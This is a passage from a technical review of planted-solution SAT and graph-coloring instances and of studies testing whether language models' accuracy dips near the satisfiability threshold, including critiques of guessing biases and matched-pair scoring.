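Achlioptas, Jia and Moore did this by planting an assignment A and its opposite, which reverses every value in A. The generator rejects any clause that either assignment violates. Six of the eight sign patterns remain, three with one literal true under A and three with two. Across these six patterns, exactly half of the literals agree with A, so the vote does not reveal A.

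The resulting formulas were nearly as hard for zChaff as unsatisfiable random formulas of the same size and density. With 10,000 variables, WalkSAT took as long on them as on ordinary random formulas below the threshold, and at a density of about 4.2 it failed to finish within 100 million steps. But its running time grows only polynomially with the number of variables n, as about n^2.3 in the experiments of Barthel and colleagues. Once a few neighboring variables agree with one of the two assignments, WalkSAT becomes more likely to set others to match it. The formulas became much easier when Achlioptas and colleagues started WalkSAT with 75% of the values matching one planted assignment.

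Barthel and colleagues had already proposed a more general repair, which is to plant one assignment but draw the types of clause with unequal probabilities. Let p0 be the probability of a clause whose three literals are all true under A, p1 that of each of the three patterns with two true literals, and p2 that of each of the three with one. The average number of true literals minus false ones in a clause is then

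3p0 + 3p1 − 3p2.

The bias vanishes when p2 = p0 + p1. Since the seven probabilities add up to 1, only p0 can then be chosen freely, from 0 to 1/4. Setting p0 = 0 gives the pair of opposite assignments again.

Pairs of literals can also carry information about A, so balancing single literals is not enough. In a balanced planted formula, two literals in the same clause have the same truth value under A with probability (1 + 2p0)/3. This probability is one third at p0 = 0 and reaches one half, as in an ordinary random formula, only at p0 = 1/4. A solver can't read A directly from a pair, but it can infer whether two variables probably have equal or opposite values and combine many such hints.

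The table gives the percentages for five recipes. The last column shows how often two literals of a clause are both true or both false under A.

| Recipe | Clauses with 3 / 2 / 1 true literals | Literals agreeing with A | Pairs with equal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive planting | 14 / 43 / 43 | 57 | 43 |
| Two opposite assignments (p0 = 0) | 0 / 50 / 50 | 50 | 33 |
| Golden ratio (p0 ≈ 0.073) | 7 / 35 / 57 | 50 | 38 |
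| p0 = 0.15 | 15 / 20 / 65 | 50 | 43 |
| Parity (p0 = 1/4) | 25 / 0 / 75 | 50 | 50 |

Barthel and colleagues found that WalkSAT's running time becomes exponential once p0 exceeds about 0.077, with the worst cases at densities above 4.25. They conjectured that the hardest formulas have p0 close to 1/4.

*Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively* (Jia, Moore and Strain, 2005) introduced the golden-ratio recipe. It gives each clause with t true literals a weight of q^t, with q below 1, so clauses with many true literals become rarer. At q = 0.618, the golden ratio, true and false literals are equally common on average. At a density of 5.5, WalkSAT's running time on these formulas grew exponentially over the sizes tested, up to 600 variables, and the formulas were about as hard for zChaff as ordinary random ones.

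Smaller values of q make the formulas deceptive, because most literals then disagree with A. With q = 0.4, 200 variables and densities above 5, WalkSAT typically failed even with 10,000 restarts of 10,000 steps each. This works against solvers that favor each variable's more frequent sign, but someone who knows how the formulas were generated can write a solver that does the opposite. At q = 0.3, about 58% of literals disagree with A, so choosing each variable's less frequent sign recovers as much of A as the majority vote does on a naively planted formula.

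The balanced version turned out to be weaker than the tests had suggested. In *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT*, Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová (2012) analyzed it with physics methods that are widely trusted but not fully proved. They concluded that golden-ratio 3-SAT is easy for simulated annealing, a form of local search that accepts some bad moves early on and fewer as it proceeds. At densities above about 2.99, the search drifts towards the planted assignment, and at lower densities the formulas have so few clauses that they are easy anyway. The recipe has p0 ≈ 0.073, just below the boundary of 0.077 that Barthel and colleagues had estimated ten years earlier. Krzakala and colleagues confirmed the general pattern of those earlier results, including a hard region near p0 = 1/4 and above the satisfiability threshold.

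The ideal is quiet planting, in which planted formulas have the same statistical properties as ordinary random ones. For golden-ratio 3-SAT, planting is quiet only up to a density of 2.99, so it cannot supply typical satisfiable formulas at the threshold. Quiet planting works better for some other problems. Krzakala and Zdeborová (2009) showed in *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* that a simple planting method leaves many properties of random graph coloring unchanged. Swapping the names of the colors turns one valid coloring into another, so no node is biased toward a particular color. *Hiding solutions in model RB* (2021) reports that planted instances are almost as hard as ordinary ones in a family of problems where the number of values per variable grows with the number of variables.

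### Parity constraints

At p0 = 1/4, A makes either one or three literals of every clause true, never two. Such clauses come from parity constraints, which state whether the number of true variables in a group is odd or even. "An odd number of x, y and z are true" is equivalent to four clauses:

- x or y or z
- x or ¬y or ¬z
- ¬x or y or ¬z
- ¬x or ¬y or z

To plant a solution A, a generator picks three variables, computes the parity of their values in A, and writes that parity constraint as four clauses. Each variable appears twice plain and twice negated in those clauses, whatever its value in A, and each pair of variables appears once in each of the four sign combinations. A solver therefore has to consider all three literals together to learn anything.

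In *From spin glasses to hard satisfiable formulas*, Jia, Moore and Selman used this to build very difficult instances. They arranged the variables in a square grid, placed a parity constraint on each small triangle of neighbors, and hid the solution by reversing randomly chosen variables. On a 16 by 16 grid of 256 variables, WalkSAT found no solution within a billion steps. zChaff needed about 39,000 decisions, compared with about 1,400 for randomly arranged parity constraints of the same size. Survey propagation, a method from physics that does very well on random 3-SAT near the threshold, failed on a grid with only 25 variables.

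Yet a modest change to local search was enough to solve the grid formulas. The modified program accepts any step that leaves at most d more violated clauses than the best assignment so far. With d = 5, it solved the 16-by-16 formulas in all 50 trials, after a median of 1.1 million steps. With d = 4 or d = 6, it solved none within ten million steps.

Gaussian elimination, the school method for systems of linear equations, needs no search at all. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and treat 1 + 1 as 0. Take these four constraints:

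- x + y + z = 1
- x + y + w = 0
- x + z + w = 0
- y + z + w = 1

Adding the first two equations cancels x and y and leaves z + w = 1. Substituting that into the third gives x = 1, and into the fourth gives y = 0. The first equation then gives z = 0, so w = 1. The procedure needs no guessing or backtracking, and its running time grows at most as n^3. It also works if the generator includes only one of the four clauses for each constraint, because a solver written for this recipe can reconstruct the other three.

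A parity formula can thus be among the hardest known for backtracking and local search but easy for another method. This makes a language model's score hard to interpret, because a model that recognizes the groups of four clauses could solve the formula by elimination, without any of the search that the tester meant to measure.

*On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (2013) compares planting recipes by their *distribution complexity*, the smallest number of literals in a clause that must be examined together to reveal a bias. It is 1 for naive planting, 2 for the balanced recipes with p0 below 1/4, and 3 for parity. *Subsampled Power Iteration* (2014) gives an algorithm that recovers the planted assignment of n variables from about n^(r/2) × log n clauses when the complexity r is at least 2. For 1,000 variables and r = 3, n^(r/2) alone is more than 31,000,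 while a formula at the threshold has 4,267 clauses.

Ahmadi and colleagues prove limits of this kind for statistical algorithms, which obtain information about a formula only by estimating averages over its clauses. These include many standard methods, such as simulated annealing. The limits do not apply to Gaussian elimination, because it combines individual clauses exactly. *Solving Random Planted CSPs below the n^(k/2) Threshold* (2025) describes an algorithm that needs fewer clauses if it runs longer.

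In the same work, Ahmadi and colleagues show how to plant several solutions at chosen distances from one another. In 3-SAT, planting more solutions weakens the protection. Their construction can hide one solution with a complexity of 3, but three solutions only with a complexity of 2. Longer clauses allow more solutions at the same level of protection.

Plain elimination fails if even a few of the equations are wrong. Setting p0 to 0.24 instead of 0.25 gives about 2% of clauses two true literals, and each of those clauses yields a wrong equation. Barthel and colleagues expected the hardest formulas in this region. But 2% is too little to make small instances hard. With 100 variables, a solver can pick 100 clauses at random and treat them as equations, and about one time in eight they will all be correct. It can check the resulting values against the rest of the formula and try again if they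 fail. With 1,000 variables, it would need 1,000 correct clauses, and the chance of picking them at random is about one in 600 million.

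## Do language models do worst near the threshold?

Most of the models that Hazra and colleagues tested did worst near the threshold, by a wide margin. Their study is the main evidence on this question, but parts of its design limit what we can conclude about reasoning from the results.

### The 3-SAT experiment

The models received about 5,000 formulas from the pool described in the previous section, which goes up to ten variables and a density of 11, or 110 clauses. The formulas were presented either as menu puzzles or as lists of numbers, with instructions to work step by step. In the decision version, a model had to answer "yes" or "no". In the search version, it had to produce a witness or report that none exists. For the menu puzzle, it had to list the dishes to order and the dishes to leave out, or return two empty lists if no solution existed.

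The four standard models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's V3. The fifth model, DeepSeek R1, was a reasoning model. Hazra and colleagues chose it partly because its visible working let them confirm that it wrote out its search token by token and did not call a hidden search program. The standard models had budgets of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, while R1 could use up to 32,000 for its working.

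On the search version of the menu puzzle, accuracy was high at low densities, fell around the threshold, and rose again at high densities. The four standard models dropped to about 10% in the hard region. R1's accuracy fell there too, but it was still higher than the other models' accuracy in the easy regions. The decision version showed a similar trend. Putting three solved examples in the prompt did not help in the hard region. Hazra and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, another reasoning model, and like R1 it did much better than the standard models.

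### The satisfiability ratio

The satisfiability ratio is the number of solutions divided by 2^n, the number of possible assignments. The five-clause formula in the first section has three solutions among eight assignments, so its ratio is 3/8. This is also the probability that a random guess satisfies the formula.

Hazra and colleagues plotted accuracy on satisfiable formulas against this ratio, separately for the easy and hard regions. In both regions, the standard models did better at higher ratios. R1's accuracy stayed about the same across ratios, which they compare to the behavior of a classical solver. In the hard region, though, R1 often recognized that a formula was satisfiable but failed to find a solution.

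We would expect the standard models' results from a program that makes a plausible guess and is poor at repairing it. But the ratio also depends on the size of the formula. The first-moment calculation gives an average ratio of (7/8)^m for random formulas with m clauses. At a fixed density, adding variables also adds clauses, which lowers the average ratio. The table shows this for density 4. Its second column gives the density at which half the formulas are satisfiable, using the known value for three variables and Crawford and Auton's straight line for the others.

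| Variables | Crossover density | Clauses at density 4 | Average ratio at density 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.3 | 12 | 20% |
| 5 | 5.4 | 20 | 6.9% |
| 8 | 4.9 | 32 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 4.8 | 40 | 0.5% |

Within the hard region, then, formulas with high ratios tend to be small, with fewer clauses to read and fewer values to track. The plots combine all sizes, so size may explain some of the apparent effect of scarce solutions. R1's flat curve is easier to interpret, since neither fewer solutions nor the accompanying extra clauses seem to have affected R1's performance much.

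### 2-SAT and Horn formulas

Hazra and colleagues repeated the experiment on two kinds of formula that can be solved by fast methods. One was 2-SAT, where the standard models' accuracy dipped around the threshold density of 1. These formulas had densities from 1 to 10, so the data could show accuracy rising as density increased past the threshold, but not whether it had fallen as density approached the threshold from below. Only 4,860 of the 29,600 formulas in the pool were satisfiable, and most of those must have had low densities. Accuracy therefore dipped where models most often had to find an assignment and recovered where "no solution" was nearly always correct.

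The other kind was Horn formulas, in which each clause has at most one literal without a negation. Such a clause works as a rule, for example "if x and y are true, then z is true". To solve a Horn formula, a program starts with every variable false and changes a variable to true only when a rule forces it to, so it never has to guess. The formulas in this experiment had clauses of one or three literals, and 5,036 of the 31,200 were satisfiable. Horn formulas also have a satisfiability threshold, but the standard models' accuracy showed no clear pattern.

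R1 scored nearly 100% on both kinds, with no dip at either threshold. A change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable formulas is evidently not enough to lower R1's scores. R1 did worse on 3-SAT, where a solver may have to explore many branches.

### The change between 2024 and 2025

An earlier version of the study used the same design but reached a much harsher conclusion. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, tested mainly GPT-4 Turbo and compared it with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and Mixtral. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell to about 10% in the hard region and recovered at higher densities. The other models' accuracy stayed low beyond the threshold, a pattern the paper calls "Easy-Hard-Hard". It concludes that language models are "incapable of performing true reasoning" and predicts that larger models are unlikely to do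 radically better in the hard region.

In the 2025 version's main comparison, the four standard models were newer but also scored about 10% in the hard region, so the prediction held for models of that type. R1 was the exception. DeepSeek made it by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and Hazra and colleagues suggest that this taught it to search. The comparison with V3 supports them, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training because R1 also had up to four times the token budget.

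In 2025, the researchers also had a new kind of evidence because they could read R1's working. They found recognizable backtracking in it, which a later section examines. They now describe R1 as showing signs of having learned the underlying reasoning, though they note that it often stops before its search is complete. Their view of the other models changed less. They still attribute those models' success in the easy regions to statistical patterns, and their failure in the hard region to the lack of such patterns.

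### Does the dip show reliance on shortcuts?

The argument is based on a comparison with solvers, which finish quickly in the easy regions because their rules of thumb exploit statistical features of the formula. Near the threshold, these rules stop helping and solvers have to search. Language models also do well in the easy regions and badly near the threshold, so they too must depend on statistical features and be unable to search when those features are gone. One such feature is prompt length, which grew from about 500 tokens at low densities to about 1,200 at high densities in the 2024 experiments.

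The comparison with solvers is weak for formulas this small, because a solver finishes them almost instantly at any density. Even trying all 1,024 assignments would take only roughly 8,000 clause checks, since a typical assignment can be rejected after about eight. Those checks, written out in full, would not fit in a budget of 8,000 tokens, but backtracking needs far fewer. The standard models' failures suggest that they could not reliably carry out even a fairly short systematic search, but do not show what happens when a solver's heuristics fail.

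The location of the dip is also uncertain. All the crossovers in the table above are well above 4.267, so at that density most formulas of every size in the pool are satisfiable. Hazra and colleagues define the hard region as the densities where the probability that a formula is satisfiable is neither 0 nor 1. In their pool, unsatisfiable formulas appear from a density of 2.6 and some satisfiable ones remain at 11, so most of the range is hard by that definition. The curves also combine all sizes, and at least some of them average over four neighboring densities.

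The mix of formula sizes also changes with density. Based on the number of formulas Hazra and colleagues generated at each size, the average is about 7.4 variables at densities up to 6 and 6.5 at higher densities. Smaller formulas could therefore account for some of the recovery at high density. Hazra and colleagues argue that inherent hardness explains the decline better than size does, but showing this would require a separate curve for each size.

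The mix of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas matters even more, because it changes what counts as success. At low density a model has to find one of many solutions, and at high density it usually only has to report that there are none. A model that guessed on short prompts and answered "no solution" on long ones would do fairly well at both ends without searching. This supports the paper's claim that high accuracy in the easy regions is poor evidence of reasoning.

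But such a shortcut does not explain a score of 10% in the hard region. A model that reported no solution for every formula would score 50% at the crossover, and probably at least 25% at density 4.3 with ten variables. To score only 10%, the standard models must often have proposed assignments that violated a clause, including for formulas with no solution. The decision results are consistent with this, since every model except R1 had difficulty recognizing unsatisfiable formulas.

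Another explanation for the dip is that a model searches but makes mistakes. Suppose it makes errors in 1% of its steps and never corrects them. It would complete a 20-step search correctly 82% of the time, but a 200-step search only 13% of the time. Its accuracy would be lowest where searches are longest, as the shortcut theory predicts for a model that cannot search at all. Hazra and colleagues in effect accept this explanation for R1, whose accuracy also dips and whose failures they attribute to incomplete and faulty search. The dip alone therefore doesn't show whether a model searches with errors or cannot search at all.

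In another experiment, they asked GPT-4 Turbo only to translate the menu puzzle into a formula, then gave the formula to MiniSAT. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% at every density, so the model could understand the puzzle and copy each clause correctly once. Solving the puzzle requires returning to the clauses many times as the assignment changes, which leaves much more room for error.

*Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) points out that density and solver effort change together near the threshold, so a dip in accuracy there cannot show which of them affects the model. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested 12 models on formulas with 75 variables and found no dip, for reasons the next section explains.

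### Graph coloring

Graph coloring is the closest parallel outside SAT. In *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring*, Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) gave models coloring problems on random networks of four to eight nodes, with two to four colors. For the larger networks, they drew 50 examples at each number of edges, or used every possible network if there were 50 or fewer. They presented the same problem in several ways, such as an abstract graph or a group of friends who don't want to wear the same color of shirt.

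Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B typically scored close to 100% on networks with few edges and did worse as the number of edges grew. Their accuracy always fell below 50% at some point with seven nodes and three colors, and below 30% with eight nodes and four colors. When there were so many edges that no network had a valid coloring, accuracy recovered completely in some cases and kept falling to almost zero in others.

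The right-hand side of these curves depends partly on how readily a model answers "impossible". Heyman and Zylberberg compared a prompt that asked whether a valid coloring exists with one that told the model to color the network, or say if this was impossible. Where the second wording made a clear difference, it tended to lower accuracy on networks with no valid coloring, so wording alone can change the shape of the curve.

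Two reasoning models, o1-mini and R1, did much better. In the middle range of edge counts, their error rate stayed below 20% for every type of problem. Most of their errors were on networks that are hard to color greedily, that is, one node at a time without revising earlier choices. On eight-node networks presented as abstract graphs, R1's error rate rose from about 3% for networks of medium greedy difficulty to about 10.5% for the hardest. Heyman and Zylberberg took this as a sign that reasoning models were still weak at exploring alternatives.

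Their next paper, *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (Heyman and Zylberberg, 2025), overturned that conclusion. They tested the same two models on 711 colorable networks, all with eight nodes and either 19 or 20 edges. Among networks with the same number of edges, the models made fewer errors on those that were harder to color greedily. The earlier trend had mixed the effect of greedy difficulty with that of the number of edges. A hardness profile for 3-SAT could mislead in the same way if it mixes the effect of density with that of the number of clauses.

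The second paper also found a different source of error, invented edges. A model would write in its working that two nodes were connected when the prompt listed no such edge, and then sometimes conclude that a colorable network was impossible to color. On the abstract version with eight nodes, R1 wrongly answered "impossible" 39 times, and in 33 of those cases it had invented edges that would have made the answer correct. For Grok 3 Mini at its low reasoning setting, invented edges explained only 17 of 143 such answers.

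Heyman and Zylberberg tested whether the invented edges caused the errors. The models most often invented an edge between the two highest-numbered nodes, so the researchers built networks that lacked that edge and would become uncolorable if it were added. Almost all the models had higher error rates on these networks.

Even a model that searches perfectly can be less accurate near a threshold if it misreads the problem. Adding an edge by mistake usually leaves a sparse network colorable, and it can't change the answer for a network that is already uncolorable. The mistake is most likely to change the answer when the network is barely colorable. Every network in a set of colorable eight-node networks with 20 to 23 edges could be made uncolorable by adding one edge, but most colorable networks with fewer edges could not. A constant rate of misreading would therefore cause the most wrong answers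 near the crossover. The same should be true of 3-SAT, where a single misread clause can eliminate the last solution near the threshold.

At these sizes, the dip had almost disappeared for the best models of early 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, made no errors in 2,500 attempts at the abstract version with eight nodes and two errors in the version with shirts. xAI's Grok 3 Mini made no errors in the abstract version and five in the version with shirts. A network with eight nodes and four colors has 65,536 possible colorings, far more than the 1,024 assignments of a ten-variable formula. Heyman and Zylberberg then tried 500 networks with 12 nodes and six colors, half of them colorable, and these two models' error rates rose to at most a few percent.

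*Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner* (2026) covers larger networks, but it tests small neural models trained for the task, not language models. The researchers trained a separate model at each of seven densities on 3-coloring problems with 40 nodes. Accuracy was 36.2% at an average of 3 edges per node (counting each edge at both ends), 27.6% at 3.25, and zero from 3.5 upwards. Only 7% of networks were uncolorable at 3.5, and half were uncolorable somewhere between 4 and 4.5. The predicted threshold for very large networks is about 4.69. The models therefore failed completely well before the crossover, and accuracy did not recover afterwards because the researchers used only colorable networks.

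### Where no threshold test exists

Very little work covers problems other than SAT and graph coloring. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) tests language models on deciding whether all the sentences in a random set of English sentences can be true together, and looks for a similar transition in these sets. It defines the transition region as the settings at which 35% to 65% of the sets are satisfiable. That definition would also suit small 3-SAT formulas, because it uses the measured crossover instead of the threshold for infinitely large formulas.

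No one appears to have tested language models on Latin squares or logic-grid puzzles across a range of constraint densities. For Latin squares, a tester could vary the number of erased cells and check whether accuracy dips at the intermediate values, where the puzzles are hardest for solvers. Logic grids are less suitable because their designers normally choose clues that leave exactly one solution, so there is no change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable. Pati and colleagues report that accuracy on ZebraLogic, the logic-grid benchmark, collapses as puzzles get larger, but this is an effect of size and does not show whether accuracy dips near a threshold.

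Some recent tests include suitable problems but do not vary their density across the transition. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) contains 70 random 3-coloring problems, all uncolorable and most with ten nodes or fewer. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes networks with barely enough colors as the hardest for reasoning models, in arguing for coloring as a test.

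The closest evidence for models released in 2026 comes from MathConstraint, a benchmark that includes Latin squares and graph coloring. Pati and colleagues report that, without tools, GPT-5.5 scored 66.9% on its main set of 329 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro 51.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 42.6%. The same models scored between 84% and 88% on an easier set. The main set includes only problems that at least one leading model had failed, so scores on it are lower than they would be on a random sample. The benchmark's generator makes problems harder by changing parameters such as size, but it does not vary any one type of problem across its threshold. There appears to be no published test of the strongest models of late 2026 across the threshold of 3-SAT or any other constraint problem.

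## Does a correct verdict show that the model solved the problem?

A correct verdict does not by itself show that the model solved the problem, because a guesser can score well without reading the clauses. Suppose the guesser knows only the density of each formula and the fraction p of formulas at that density that are satisfiable. Its best strategy is to always give the more common answer for that density, which is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). If p is 99% at a low density, 80% at a higher one, 50% at the crossover and 1% far above it, the guesser scores 99%, 80%, 50% and 99% respectively.

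On a graph these scores form an easy-hard-easy curve with its lowest point at the crossover. The dip even narrows as formulas grow, because the transition does. A language model could use the same strategy by judging the density from the length of the prompt. When a test asks only for verdicts, a curve of this shape is therefore no evidence of search. (Guessing cannot account for the much lower scores that Hazra and colleagues measured on their search version.)

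Answering "satisfiable" to every formula gives an accuracy of p, the fraction of formulas that are satisfiable. This accuracy falls from nearly 100% to nearly zero as the density increases, and it does not rise again. Most of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested had accuracy curves like this.

### The bias towards "satisfiable"

Zhang and colleagues gave 12 models random 3-SAT formulas with 75 variables, at densities of 3.5, 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5. They drew 320 formulas at each density and used MiniSat to determine whether each was satisfiable. They instructed each model to work step by step and then report its verdict, the number of choices it had made, the number of conflicts it had met and, for a satisfiable formula, a value for every variable.

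At a density of 3.5, all the formulas were satisfiable, and most models scored at or near 100%. From 5.0 upwards, most scores were close to zero. The models kept answering "satisfiable" at densities where almost no formulas were satisfiable, so their accuracy followed the share of satisfiable formulas. This is why the study found no dip near the threshold.

Only GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, answered "satisfiable" steadily less often as density rose, though its decline came later and was gentler than the decline in the true share of satisfiable formulas. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1 leaned towards "unsatisfiable", which fits its relatively low score at density 3.5 and its relatively high score from 5.0 upwards. On standard classification scores, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model with no reasoning training, ranked in the same tier as o1 and DeepSeek's reasoning model. This is less surprising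 given that a model that guesses at random gets about half the verdicts right at any density, and so beats a model that always answers "satisfiable" wherever most formulas are unsatisfiable.

The models' reports of how many choices they made were no more informative. MiniSat's median number of choices peaked sharply near the threshold, while the models' reported numbers stayed low or fluctuated without a peak there. A model can invent such a number, and Zhang and colleagues left these reports out of their later analysis.

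The experiment has some weaknesses as a test of search. The crossover for 75 variables is at a density of about 4.3, between two of the densities tested, so the experiment could have missed a narrow dip. The prompt also included an instruction to output only the requested items "with no extra explanation", and a standard model that followed it literally may have written no working.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues drew formulas at densities from 3.5 to 4.0, where unsatisfiable formulas are uncommon, and kept only the unsatisfiable ones, 70 for each of 13 sizes from 5 to 140 variables. A guess based on density would therefore always be wrong. The share of correct verdicts fell as formulas grew, with sharp drops from 25 variables onwards. GPT-5, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning model did best, while general-purpose models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku failed almost completely on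 larger formulas. But a program that always answered "unsatisfiable" would have scored 100%, so a good score could also come from a bias toward that answer, which is a real possibility for o1 given its leaning in the first experiment.

The bias towards "satisfiable" also appears in puzzles written as stories. *SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,100 of these, where random guessing would score 50%. In the hardest group (31 to 50 clauses), GPT-4o got 81.1% of the satisfiable puzzles right and 18.9% of the unsatisfiable ones. It answered "satisfiable" about 81% of the time whether or not a solution existed, so its verdicts carried no information. Wei and colleagues suggest that unsatisfiable puzzles are harder because they may require a search through every assignment. But difficulty alone would only lower the accuracy of a model that guesses evenly towards 50%, not to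 18.9%.

Some reasoning models show the bias less or not at all. In the same group, o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored 91.1% on satisfiable puzzles and 65.0% on unsatisfiable ones, while DeepSeek R1 scored 71.4% and 83.6%. An average over both kinds of puzzle hides these differences. *Beyond Clause Count* also reports this problem for several other families of formula.

Part of the bias may come from the procedure a model follows. Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, found that when Llama and OLMo models wrongly called a formula satisfiable, their working contained more checking of candidate assignments and less search for contradictions than correct working did. They then tried two new prompts on unsatisfiable formulas on which Llama 3 70B had scored 13.3%. When they gave the model a general request to try again carefully, it scored 10.0%. When they told it to split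 the problem into cases, follow forced consequences and look for contradictions, it scored 85.0%.

That is a large effect, but the prompt also required the model to check a complete assignment before answering "satisfiable", and Sourav and Balwani reran only unsatisfiable formulas. A prompt that merely made the model answer "unsatisfiable" more often would also have raised the score. Running the same prompt on satisfiable formulas would show how much of the gain came from a shift toward that answer.

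### Balanced labels and matched pairs

The simplest defense against guessing is to use equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas at each density and size. Balancing only the overall totals is not enough. A test with half its formulas at density 3.5 and half at 5.5 could have almost perfectly balanced labels, and the density-only guesser would still score nearly 100%. Sampling only from the transition region, as *Natural Language Satisfiability* defines it, limits this guesser to 65%.

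Even with balanced labels, some other surface feature might distinguish satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones. Matched pairs address this by putting each satisfiable formula beside a nearly identical unsatisfiable one. Selsam, Lamm and colleagues built such pairs to train a neural network called NeuroSAT in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2018), because they worried that it might otherwise learn to predict satisfiability from crude statistics. Their generator adds random clauses until the formula becomes unsatisfiable, then negates one literal in the last clause to make it satisfiable again.

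Negating any one literal in the last clause always produces a satisfiable formula. That clause eliminated every remaining solution, so all its literals are false in each of them, and negating one makes the clause true in all of them. In the eight-clause formula of the first section, for example, clause 8, "x or ¬y or ¬z", excludes the last solution, in which x is false and y and z are true. Changing ¬y to y makes clause 8 true in that solution, so the formula is satisfiable.

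Selsam and colleagues generated formulas in pairs. At 40 variables, each formula had almost 200 clauses, and the two formulas in a pair differed in one literal out of about a thousand. A conventional neural network trained on these pairs could not exceed 50% accuracy even on its training data.

Zhang and colleagues took the unsatisfiable formulas from their second experiment and looked for a small edit that made each one satisfiable. They tried reversing a literal, then replacing a literal with one for another variable, then deleting a clause, and stopped as soon as MiniSat found the result satisfiable. They found such an edit for every formula, and it changed the number of clauses by at most one.

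They score a model by its Accurate Differentiation Rate, the fraction of pairs in which both verdicts are right. Let s be the fraction of satisfiable members that the model gets right and u the fraction of unsatisfiable members. Ordinary accuracy is (s + u)/2, and the pair rate obeys

max(0, s + u − 1) ≤ pair rate ≤ min(s, u) ≤ (s + u)/2.

A model that always answers "satisfiable" has s = 1 and u = 0, so its accuracy is 0.5 and its pair rate is 0. With s = 1 and u = 0.6, accuracy is 0.8 and the pair rate is 0.6. The density-only guesser also has a pair rate of 0 when the members of each pair have equal density, as does any other guesser that relies only on features both members share.

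*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposed giving credit for a group of similar test items only if a model gets all of them right. *SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to 140 pairs of nearly identical formulas with 3 to 16 variables.

### How models score on pairs

Zhang and colleagues often measured pair rates close to 1 on 3-SAT pairs with five or ten variables. From 25 variables onwards, every model except GPT-5 had an accuracy of around 0.5, and pair rates often fell below 0.2. GPT-5's pair rate was 0.79 at 25 variables, so its accuracy was between 0.79 and about 0.90.

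At 50 variables GPT-5's rate was 0.35, but only about 20% of its runs finished before the time limit. If unfinished runs had counted as wrong, the rate could not have exceeded 0.20, so it must cover only pairs in which both runs finished. With the usual 70 pairs, at most 14 could have met that condition. Five correct pairs out of 14 would give 0.36, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.6. The finished runs may also have been on easier formulas. The result reflects the time limit more than the quality of GPT-5's verdicts, and Zhang and colleagues left it out of their graph.

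On 2-SAT pairs, GPT-5's rate stayed high up to 50 variables, the largest size tested. DeepSeek's reasoning model dipped at 25, and Claude Opus 4 got almost no pairs right beyond ten variables because it kept answering "satisfiable". GPT-5's success suggests that it can follow chains of forced values through a formula with 50 variables, and that branching causes its trouble in 3-SAT. But a 2-SAT formula near its threshold has about a quarter as many clauses as a 3-SAT formula near its own, so the shorter text may explain some of the difference between GPT-5's 2-SAT and 3-SAT results.

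Zhang and colleagues also translated their 3-SAT pairs into two other problems. In vertex cover, the task is to choose at most k nodes of a network so that every edge touches a chosen node. In their packing problem, objects must fit into a three-dimensional grid under rules about where each may go. Each translated problem has a solution exactly when the original formula does.

With all models pooled, the verdict on the vertex cover problem matched the verdict on the formula in 75.3% of cases. When the two differed, the formula verdict was right 73% of the time. GPT-5's pair rate at 25 variables fell from 0.79 to about 0.27. Verdicts on packing problems matched those on formulas in 80.2% of cases, and when they differed, the two were about equally likely to be right.

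The size of the translated problem may explain much of GPT-5's drop. The textbook translation to vertex cover turns each variable into two joined nodes and each clause into a triangle linked to the nodes for its literals. A formula with 25 variables and 100 clauses becomes a network with 350 nodes and 625 edges, and the model has to find a cover of 225 nodes.

A bias toward answering "satisfiable" could produce the high agreement that Zhang and colleagues interpret as a sign that models apply stable decision rules across representations. If a model answers "satisfiable" at random 85% of the time, regardless of the problem, its answers to the two versions match 74.5% of the time. At 90%, they match 82% of the time. Agreement is evidence of a common method only if it exceeds what the model's bias would produce.

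### What a pair rate leaves open

Independent coin flips get both verdicts right in a quarter of pairs, so the chance level for the pair rate is 0.25. Always answering "satisfiable" gives a pair rate of 0, although neither method solves anything. The pair rates below 0.2 in the 3-SAT experiment are therefore below chance. A model that answers "satisfiable" at random 80% of the time has an accuracy of 0.5 and a pair rate of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, close to what many models scored. Once accuracy has dropped to 0.5, a further fall in the pair rate reflects a growing bias rather than a further loss of skill.

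The pair rate equals s × u plus the covariance between the two verdicts, which is positive if the model tends to get both members of a pair right or both wrong. Comparing the pair rate with s × u therefore shows whether the pairing adds any information. In a small additional test, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 matched pairs of graph-coloring problems. Its accuracy was 0.77 and its pair rate 0.60, which they took as a sign that accuracy overstates reasoning. But their precision and recall figures imply that s was about 0.76 and u about 0.79. The product of these is 0.60, so the pair rate is what we would expect if errors on the two members were unrelated.

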